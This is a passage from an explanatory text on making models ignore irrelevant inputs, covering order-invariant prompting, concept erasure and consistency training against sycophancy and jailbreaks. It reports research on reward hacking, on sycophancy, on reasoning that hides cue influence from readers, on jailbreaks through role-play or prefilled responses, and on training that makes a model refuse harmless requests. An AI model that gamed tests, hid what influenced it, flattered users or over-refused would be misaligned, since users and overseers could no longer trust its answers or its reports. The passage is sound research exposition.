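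| Tree attention, no extra training | 66.8% | 66.8% | 1 |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9% | 67.9% | 1 |

Tree attention uses the same idea as Set-Based Prompting. It removed the dependence on order without lowering average accuracy, although each training step took about 1.2 times as long. Encoding the options without the question is also invariant, but its accuracy on questions such as "which is not …?" was 44.4 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the ordinary model. The comparison used one family of models, so the results may differ for others.

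If someone adds an irrelevant fourth team to the bank's prompt, the model's choice among the other three should also stay the same. Most order-invariant designs don't guarantee this, because the tokens that produce the answer use every option. Teng and colleagues prove that a rule meets both this requirement and order invariance only if it gives each option a score that depends on the question and that option alone, then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Their model, Prism-1, scores each option by the log odds of "yes" as the answer to whether that option is correct. It reached 79.5 percent accuracy on Gemma and 78.0 percent on Qwen, compared with 80.4 and 77.9 percent for ordinary prompts with the same training. However, the requirement about added options doesn't suit every question, because the right score for "none of the above" depends on the other options, which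 Prism-1 doesn't take into account.

The same approach works for other kinds of list. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, use it to rank products for recommendation. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) applies it to retrieved documents without retraining, but needs extra computation. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, apply it to prompts in which an image may come before or after the question. On one dataset, blocking attention between the image and the question cut Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 79.3 to 56.5 percent. Letting each part use the other raised it to 79.9 percent while still treating them symmetrically.

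### Erasing an attribute inside the network

Tone has no field to delete and no list of permitted rewrites. Linear concept erasure tries to remove it from a representation E, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, calculate the edit from examples whose attribute Z is known, such as complaints marked angry or calm. The bank can then apply it to new complaints without knowing their tone. The formula is

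LEACE(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) · P · Σ^(+1/2) · (E − μ),

where μ is the mean of E and Σ its covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(+1/2) rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the direction in which the averages of angry and calm complaints then differ, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for an attribute with two values, LEACE removes at most one such direction. Among all edits that multiply E by a fixed matrix and add a constant, it makes the smallest average squared change that leaves E with zero covariance with Z.

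After the edit, both groups have the same average. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, no linear predictor of tone then has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that gives every complaint the same output. This is because a linear predictor's average loss over each group is at least its loss at the group's average, where its output is the same for both groups. Returning that output for every complaint therefore does at least as well.

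This guarantee covers the expected loss but not every threshold. Suppose that after erasure, the representation is a single number z, which is 0 for every calm complaint, −1 for 90 percent of angry ones and 9 for the other 10 percent. Both groups average 0, but the rule "angry if z is below −0.5" still catches 90 percent of the angry complaints with no false alarms. A later layer can also recover the tone completely by computing ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which is 0 for calm complaints and 1 or 9 for angry ones. LEACE therefore doesn't meet the tone contract by construction, even though its guarantee is exact on the data used to calculate the erasure.

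Like the overall MMD penalty, erasure can remove too much when tone is correlated with urgency. If the representation were a single number recording only urgency, LEACE would replace it with the same value for every complaint. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over all examples from erasure among examples with the same label.

### Where exact symmetry breaks down

A model can average over every version of an input only if a program can list the transformations or they form a group that the program can average over. Polite rewrites meet neither condition. Rotations of up to 10 degrees don't form a group either, because two in a row can exceed the limit. If the model averages over that range for an image already turned by 5 degrees, it covers −5 to 15 degrees relative to the original instead of −10 to 10, so the two averages can differ. All rotations together do form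 a group, but a digit classifier that ignores all of them can't reliably tell a 6 from a 9.

Quarter turns are exact on a pixel grid, but most other rotations and changes of size introduce the estimation errors that randomized smoothing also had to bound. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) tested, on brain scans, a network designed to handle changes of size. Trained without rescaled scans, it outlined tumours better than an ordinary network trained with them (Dice scores of 0.882 and 0.846, where 1 is a perfect match). Training on rescaled scans still helped it cope with the estimation errors.

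Rounding has a similar effect. A sum of rounded numbers can depend on the order of addition, so moving the options can change the result slightly. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA on 75 questions, each in 24 orderings. The ordinary model gave the same answer in every ordering for 49.3 percent of questions. With shared positions and blocked attention between options, the share rose to 93.3 percent in 16-bit arithmetic and 100 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Fixing the order of the attention calculations also gave 100 percent, without the higher precision. A bank that relies on the proof should check the arithmetic that its deployed model uses.

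### Built-in symmetry or data augmentation

The usual alternative is data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of examples with their labels unchanged. In theory, it adds nothing to a model that is already exactly symmetric. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) proves that the original and transformed examples change such a model's parameters in the same direction. Yet *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) found that with small and medium-sized training sets, ordinary image networks trained with augmentation were more accurate than exactly invariant networks trained without it. The paper attributes part of the benefit to regularization, which would help even if invariance didn't matter.

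Results also depend on the available data and computing power. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compared transformers that predict how rigid objects move and collide. With the same training computation, the equivariant transformer did better than the ordinary one, and its lead grew when there was less data. But when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes on augmented copies of the data, it needed no more data than the equivariant one. The test of data needs used 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of what large language models use in training, so the result may not hold at their scale.

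For a contract, the violations that remain after augmentation matter as much as accuracy. *SEIS* (2026) reports that augmentation raised an invariance score for the deepest layer of an image network from about 0.28 to 0.41, which left the layer only partly invariant. After Teng and colleagues trained two models for three passes on shuffled option orders, shuffling the options once still changed 5.6 percent of one model's answers and 6.0 percent of the other's.

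## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

Suppose the bank asks a language model which team should handle a complaint, and the customer has added "I believe this is one for the loans team." An order-invariant design stops the order of the teams from affecting the answer, but the customer's guess can still affect it. The guess is a cue, which is text in a prompt that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Language models often shift their answers towards the view a user states, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Customers can word a guess in many ways and put it anywhere in the complaint, so the bank can't just delete such cues. It can instead use consistency training, which trains a language model to behave the same with and without a cue.

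### The contract for "I believe the answer is B"

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers struggle to remove sycophancy because they train and evaluate answers one at a time. A sycophantic answer can look reasonable by itself, so the requirement that a model not be sycophantic is a 2-safety property, like the bank's channel contract.

Let x₁ be a multiple-choice question and x₂ the same question with "I believe the answer is B" added, and let y₁ and y₂ be the model's answers. Pres and colleagues write the contract with two relations:

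- R(x₁, x₂): the prompts have the same meaning and differ only in the preference the user reveals.
- S(y₁, y₂): the answers have the same meaning.

R is the precondition and S the postcondition. They combine them into a score,

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The score is −1 if the prompts meet the precondition and the answers differ, and 0 in every other case.

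Language models choose their answers partly at random, so Pres and colleagues average φ over sampled answers. This average can penalise a model that ignores the cue completely. If a model answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time, with or without the cue, two independent samples agree only 52 percent of the time and the average score is −0.48. A test that uses φ should therefore give both runs the same random seed or compare how often the model gives each answer.

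Some refusal failures have the same form. A model may refuse a direct harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside role-play or fiction. Here R holds when both prompts make the same request, and S holds when the model refuses both or answers both. The contract does not detect the failure if the model also complies with the direct request, because the two responses then agree.

Developers can add the average φ to the usual training objective or treat it as a constraint. Pres and colleagues warn against training on consistency alone, since a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving vague, overcautious answers to everything. They don't claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when consistency becomes harmful rigidity.

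### Matching the words of the response

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest method, known as BCT:

1. Give the model a question without a cue and keep its response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to produce the kept response when it sees the prompt with the cue.

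This training does not require anyone to know the correct answer. The cue points to a random option so that it has no link with the target response. If the cue always pointed to a wrong option, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, on 10,000 such examples and an equal number of ordinary instructions. Every cue was a suggested answer, worded in one of 64 ways and placed at various points in the prompt. The test measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. A control model was trained similarly on its own responses to prompts without cues.

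| Cue in the test | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained cue types | 43 | 38 | 27 |

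The figures are percentage points, except those for "Are you sure?" and order, which are the share of answers that changed. Training on suggested answers also reduced the effect of quite different cues, which matters because developers can't list every cue in advance. The average fell by 16 points, and the control accounts for 5 of them. BCT had no effect on order, perhaps because there is no text for the model to ignore, and little effect on wrong arguments. Chua and colleagues suggest that models copy flawed steps from an argument, so ignoring a suggested letter doesn't help.

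### Matching the model's internal state

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model process the question itself the same way with or without irrelevant cues in the prompt. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), matches residual activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next for every token, between the two cases.

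They first checked whether this could work on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. As it read a prompt with a cue, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer on 86 percent of questions, up from 49 percent. When they replaced the activations of only one layer, it did so on 65 percent.

ACT trains the model to produce similar activations by itself. Its loss is the average, over layers l and tokens t, of

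‖h(t, l, prompt with cue) − h₀(t, l, prompt without cue)‖²,

where h is an activation of the model in training and h₀ is one from the model before training. The average covers only the run of tokens with which both prompts end, because training on all positions proved unstable. If the cue comes before the question, this run includes the whole question. If the cue comes last, almost nothing remains to match.

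Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match attention patterns instead. These are the weights that each attention head gives to other tokens, and a cue can draw weight away from the question. Their method, AttCT, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the weights with and without the cue, for every head and every token the prompts share. The divergence is zero for identical patterns and grows as they differ more.

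In tests on five models, AttCT cut biased reasoning on held-out data to about 2 percent of its original rate, substantially better than BCT. But methods that match internal states failed in two other tests. In one, an attacker wrote the opening words of the model's response. BCT eliminated the effect of this attack, while the internal methods had almost nothing to train on. This is probably because the attacker's words come after the shared prompt and can't affect its activations, so those activations already match. In the other test, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers until its responses resembled emotional distress. BCT nearly eliminated such responses, but ACT, AttCT and a related method made them more common.

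### Matching how often the model gives an answer

As a side effect, BCT discourages the model from mentioning cues, even in helpful sentences such as "You suggested B, but the figures point to A." The model wrote the target responses without seeing a cue, so the responses it learns to reproduce never mention one. According to a LessWrong summary by the inventors of a fourth method, models mention cues far less after BCT, even when the cues still influence them. This effect, which they call obfuscation, would make sycophancy harder to spot for anyone who reads the model's reasoning.

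Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present a method called RMCT in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It samples many responses to each prompt with and without an irrelevant cue, and a classifier marks which responses show a given behaviour, such as choosing option B. If the model chooses B in 20 percent of responses without the cue and 70 percent with it, reinforcement learning pushes the rate with the cue towards 20 percent.

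The reward depends only on whether a response chooses B, so the model is free to discuss the cue. This also makes the condition weaker than S, because the rate of B could match while the cue still shifted other answers from A to C. On the tests Chua and colleagues designed, RMCT reduced the influence of untrained cues at least as much as BCT in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B, and caused significantly less obfuscation.

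| Method | What training matches | Where |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The words of the response | Output |
| ACT | Residual activations | Every layer, for the tokens after the cue |
| AttCT | Attention weights | Every head, for the tokens the prompts share |
| RMCT | The rate of one chosen behaviour | Sampled responses |

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, with step-by-step thinking turned off. They trained separate versions against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. They also tried training the model on an older model's responses, and using DPO to train it to prefer its response without the cue over its response with the cue.

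The researchers tested for sycophancy by suggesting wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and measured general ability on the same questions without the suggestions.

| Training against sycophancy | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Responses from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
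| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |

Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so it had less room to improve and the gains were small. With BCT, resistance improved by 3.2 points and accuracy fell by 1.2. With ACT, resistance improved by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5. On Gemma 3 27B, resistance rose from 67.8 percent to 79.5 percent with BCT and 80.1 percent with ACT, and accuracy rose slightly.

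The effect on jailbreaks was far larger. The table shows how often the model answered disguised harmful requests from two collections, and how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training against jailbreaks | Harmful answered (ClearHarm) | Harmful answered (WildguardTest) | Harmless answered (XSTest) | Harmless answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
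| Responses from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT almost eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests from WildJailbreak. The training data could explain this. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when disguised, so every target was a refusal. A model can fit such data by ignoring the disguise or by refusing more often in general. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. The two harmless test sets contained only 86 and 105 requests. All were chosen because they look dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer of these refusals.

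Irpan and colleagues also use these results to argue for fresh target responses. A fixed set of targets can become outdated because the developer changes its refusal rules, or because the targets came from a less capable model than the one being trained. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating new targets from the current model. In the sycophancy experiments, training on targets from GPT-3.5-Turbo cut MMLU accuracy by almost 24 points, which supports the second concern. The jailbreak results are mixed. The model trained on targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older, answered more harmless requests than the model trained with BCT, but also more harmful ones.

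### Correct cues lose their influence too

A customer's correct guess about which team should handle a complaint could help a model that would otherwise choose the wrong team. The tests of all four methods used only cues that point to a wrong answer, so they couldn't show whether training also removes this help. To find out, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method on the same data in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. The data contained 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, and 239 of the suggestions were correct.

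The researchers wrote down their predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. This record makes it harder to present a lucky finding as an expected one. The record is limited because the researchers wrote later predictions after seeing earlier results, outsiders can't verify the dates, and the researchers didn't plan several of the comparisons below in advance.

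All four methods reduced the effect of the cue used in training. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of it, and BCT removed the least.

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by similar amounts. Across the training methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

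Another comparison measured the harm from wrong cues on questions the models had answered correctly, and the help from correct cues on questions they had answered wrongly. Gupta and colleagues would call training selective if the help fell by at most half as much as the harm. Instead, the help fell by 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as the harm on Gemma, and by 1.24 to 1.36 times as much on Llama for every method except BCT. BCT barely reduced the harm on Llama, and its ratio there was 3.55.

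The contract for "I believe the answer is B" requires this result, because the answer must stay the same whichever option the user names. The training objectives have the same effect, because a model can minimise each of them by ignoring the cue. Even when the suggestion was correct, BCT often trained the model to give a different answer, because the model's own answer without the cue was wrong. This happened on 144 of the 239 questions with correct suggestions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. As with the image classifiers that ignored too much, training worked, but the requirement it enforced was too broad.

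Both models are small and answered with a single letter, whereas Chua and colleagues and Imran and colleagues designed their methods for step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might behave differently. However, Gupta and colleagues cite a test by Tang and Khanna on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. After training with targets equivalent to BCT's, these models also agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

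### The position of the cue

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the cue's position mattered. Every training cue came before the question, but they tested cues before the question, just before the answer options, just after the options, and at the very end of the prompt. Training helped much more when the cue came before the options than after them. For cues at the end, ACT and AttCT reduced the tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth, and BCT increased it on Llama.

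Among cues that the untrained model had followed at similar rates, ACT on Llama still removed 82 percent of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17 percent when it came after. The cue's position therefore affects how much ACT removes, even when cues are similarly strong.

RMCT on Llama depended much less on the cue's position. The same seemed true of RMCT on Gemma, but that model had learned to answer D on 54 percent of questions without any cue, which made it appear to resist cues suggesting A, B or C. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, RMCT removed only 18 percent of the cue's effect when the cue came just after the options and 10 percent when it came at the end.

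The position result applies more to this experiment's training data than to BCT's original design, in which Chua and colleagues varied where the cue appeared. When Gupta and colleagues also varied the position, BCT worked on cues at the end of the prompt for both models, but on Llama its effect on cues at the beginning was halved. Neither model became better at telling correct cues from wrong ones.

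### The attention heads that carry the cue

Gupta and colleagues had earlier found a small group of attention heads that carry a cue to the answer. "Reader" heads attend from the answer position to the suggested letter, and "writer" heads pass much of its effect on to the answer. These heads already do this before instruction tuning. If consistency training had removed this route, the remaining errors should no longer depend on it.

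Resetting the heads to the values they have without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, about as much as in the untrained models. Resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. The cue therefore still affects the answer through these heads, and training has only weakened this effect.

Gupta and colleagues also copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the heads reproduced 49 to 73 percent of the answers that training had fixed, while copying the block after them reproduced at most 8 percent. These methods seem to weaken the cue before it reaches the heads. Gautam and colleagues had concluded that BCT works differently inside the model from the methods that match internal states, and Irpan and colleagues had concluded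 something similar about BCT and ACT. Gupta and colleagues point out that those studies didn't examine these heads, so the earlier findings and their own could both be right.

The surviving heads could make the improvement fragile, so the researchers trained the models further on ordinary instructions. All of the models then followed cues more often, but so did the original model after the same training. After subtracting that increase, the researchers found no significant loss of improvement for any method on Gemma. The results for ACT on Llama were less clear. The surviving heads therefore explain the remaining errors, but there is little evidence so far that they undo the training.

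### When the model's own responses are the problem

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault in order to study it.

One fault was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving the task's purpose. For example, a model asked to write a program might write code that returns the expected results for the known test cases and fails on everything else. Another was sycophancy. Africa and Mani trained models on arithmetic problems where users proposed an answer that was always right and the model confirmed it. At test time the proposed answers were wrong, and the models often confirmed those too.

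They tried seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, and how many of 20 runs reduced it. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (20 of 20) | −48.5 (19 of 20) |
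| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (19 of 20) | −17.5 (19 of 20) |
| Spurious correlation in restaurant reviews | +9.5 (6 of 20) | −13.2 (14 of 20) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 of 20) | +10.0 (7 of 20) |

The increase in sycophancy is clear for ACT but could be due to chance for BCT. The effect on spurious correlations, the problem that motivates many invariance contracts, could be due to chance for both methods.

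Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each fault is. Reward hacking takes many forms, and a small change to the prompt can disrupt it, so training a model to agree with itself tends to remove it. Agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works in almost any context, so the same training reinforces it. As evidence, they compared the training responses of two models of different sizes to the same prompts. The responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where both models followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it measures how two models differ, not how one model responds to altered prompts.

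They also found that choosing the best of several responses mattered less than they had expected. Training on a single response per prompt reduced reward hacking about as well, which suggests much of the benefit comes from training a model on its own output. This simpler training didn't increase sycophancy, while some methods that choose or revise responses did. BCT and ACT don't choose among responses, so the increase in sycophancy with those methods needs another explanation.

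Africa and Mani attribute the result to the target responses. Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually answered well without a cue, so training spread good behaviour. The sycophantic models often showed the fault even without a cue, so training spread the fault instead. In Africa and Mani's example, the prompt without the cue asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no proposed answer to agree with. A model that had learned to approve of everything might still respond with praise, but Africa and Mani don't analyse such responses in detail.

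The finding is weak evidence of how often this happens in products, because the researchers created the faults on purpose. In their comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions without instruction training and left it almost unchanged in those with it. Developers could still run into the problem if they apply consistency training early. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means first and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. Scores on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to 0.113 on average.

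### Ignoring a cue unless it carries evidence

Consistency training uses the model's own response to the prompt without the cue as the target. It therefore doesn't need correct answers, its targets never become outdated, and the model usually loses little accuracy. Its main weaknesses are that the target response may be wrong when the user is right, and that it may contain the fault the developer wants to remove.

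A better contract would tell the model to ignore a cue unless it carries evidence. For the bank's complaints, it could cover three kinds of addition:

- "I believe this is one for the fraud team." The model should choose the same team as before.
- "I believe this is one for the fraud team, because I never made this payment." The model should become more likely to choose fraud.
- "I believe this is one for the fraud team, because they answer fastest." The model should choose the same team as before, since the reason has nothing to do with the complaint.

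The second addition changes the content of the complaint, so it falls outside the precondition R. It needs a one-directional contract, like those in NOMOS, that requires the probability of "fraud" not to fall. The third addition is hard for current methods to handle, judging by how little BCT helped against wrong arguments.

Even a bare guess can carry evidence if the person who makes it is often right. Suppose a question has four options, the model gives B a probability of p, and the user names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B after the user suggests it is

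p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − r)/3).

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.25, the result is still 0.3, so ignoring the suggestion is right for a user who guesses at random. With r = 0.8, the result rises to 0.84, so strict invariance would ignore useful information from the user. The user may still want invariance, because people often state a guess to have it checked, and a check influenced by the guess is worthless. The contract should therefore specify whether the model gives an independent opinion or combines its view with the user's.

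Gupta and colleagues tried to build this distinction into BCT. One version treated the suggestion as right with probability r and shifted the target responses towards it accordingly. A second used the correct answers to fix wrong targets when the suggestion was right. Both preserved more of the help from correct cues than ordinary BCT but removed less of the harm from wrong ones. Neither was selective, and on Gemma the help still fell 1.45 times as much as the harm with the first version at r = 0.8, and 1.06 times as much with the second.

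Rewarding correct answers directly looks more promising. Gupta and colleagues point to *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded the correct answer whether or not the cue was right. The models kept their performance when the cue was right. However, someone has to supply the correct answers, and not needing them is the main convenience of consistency training.

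Testing the better contract also requires labels. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing correct and wrong cues on the same questions and at several positions in the prompt. To check whether the model now ignores correct cues from customers, the bank's staff would have to label a sample of complaints themselves.
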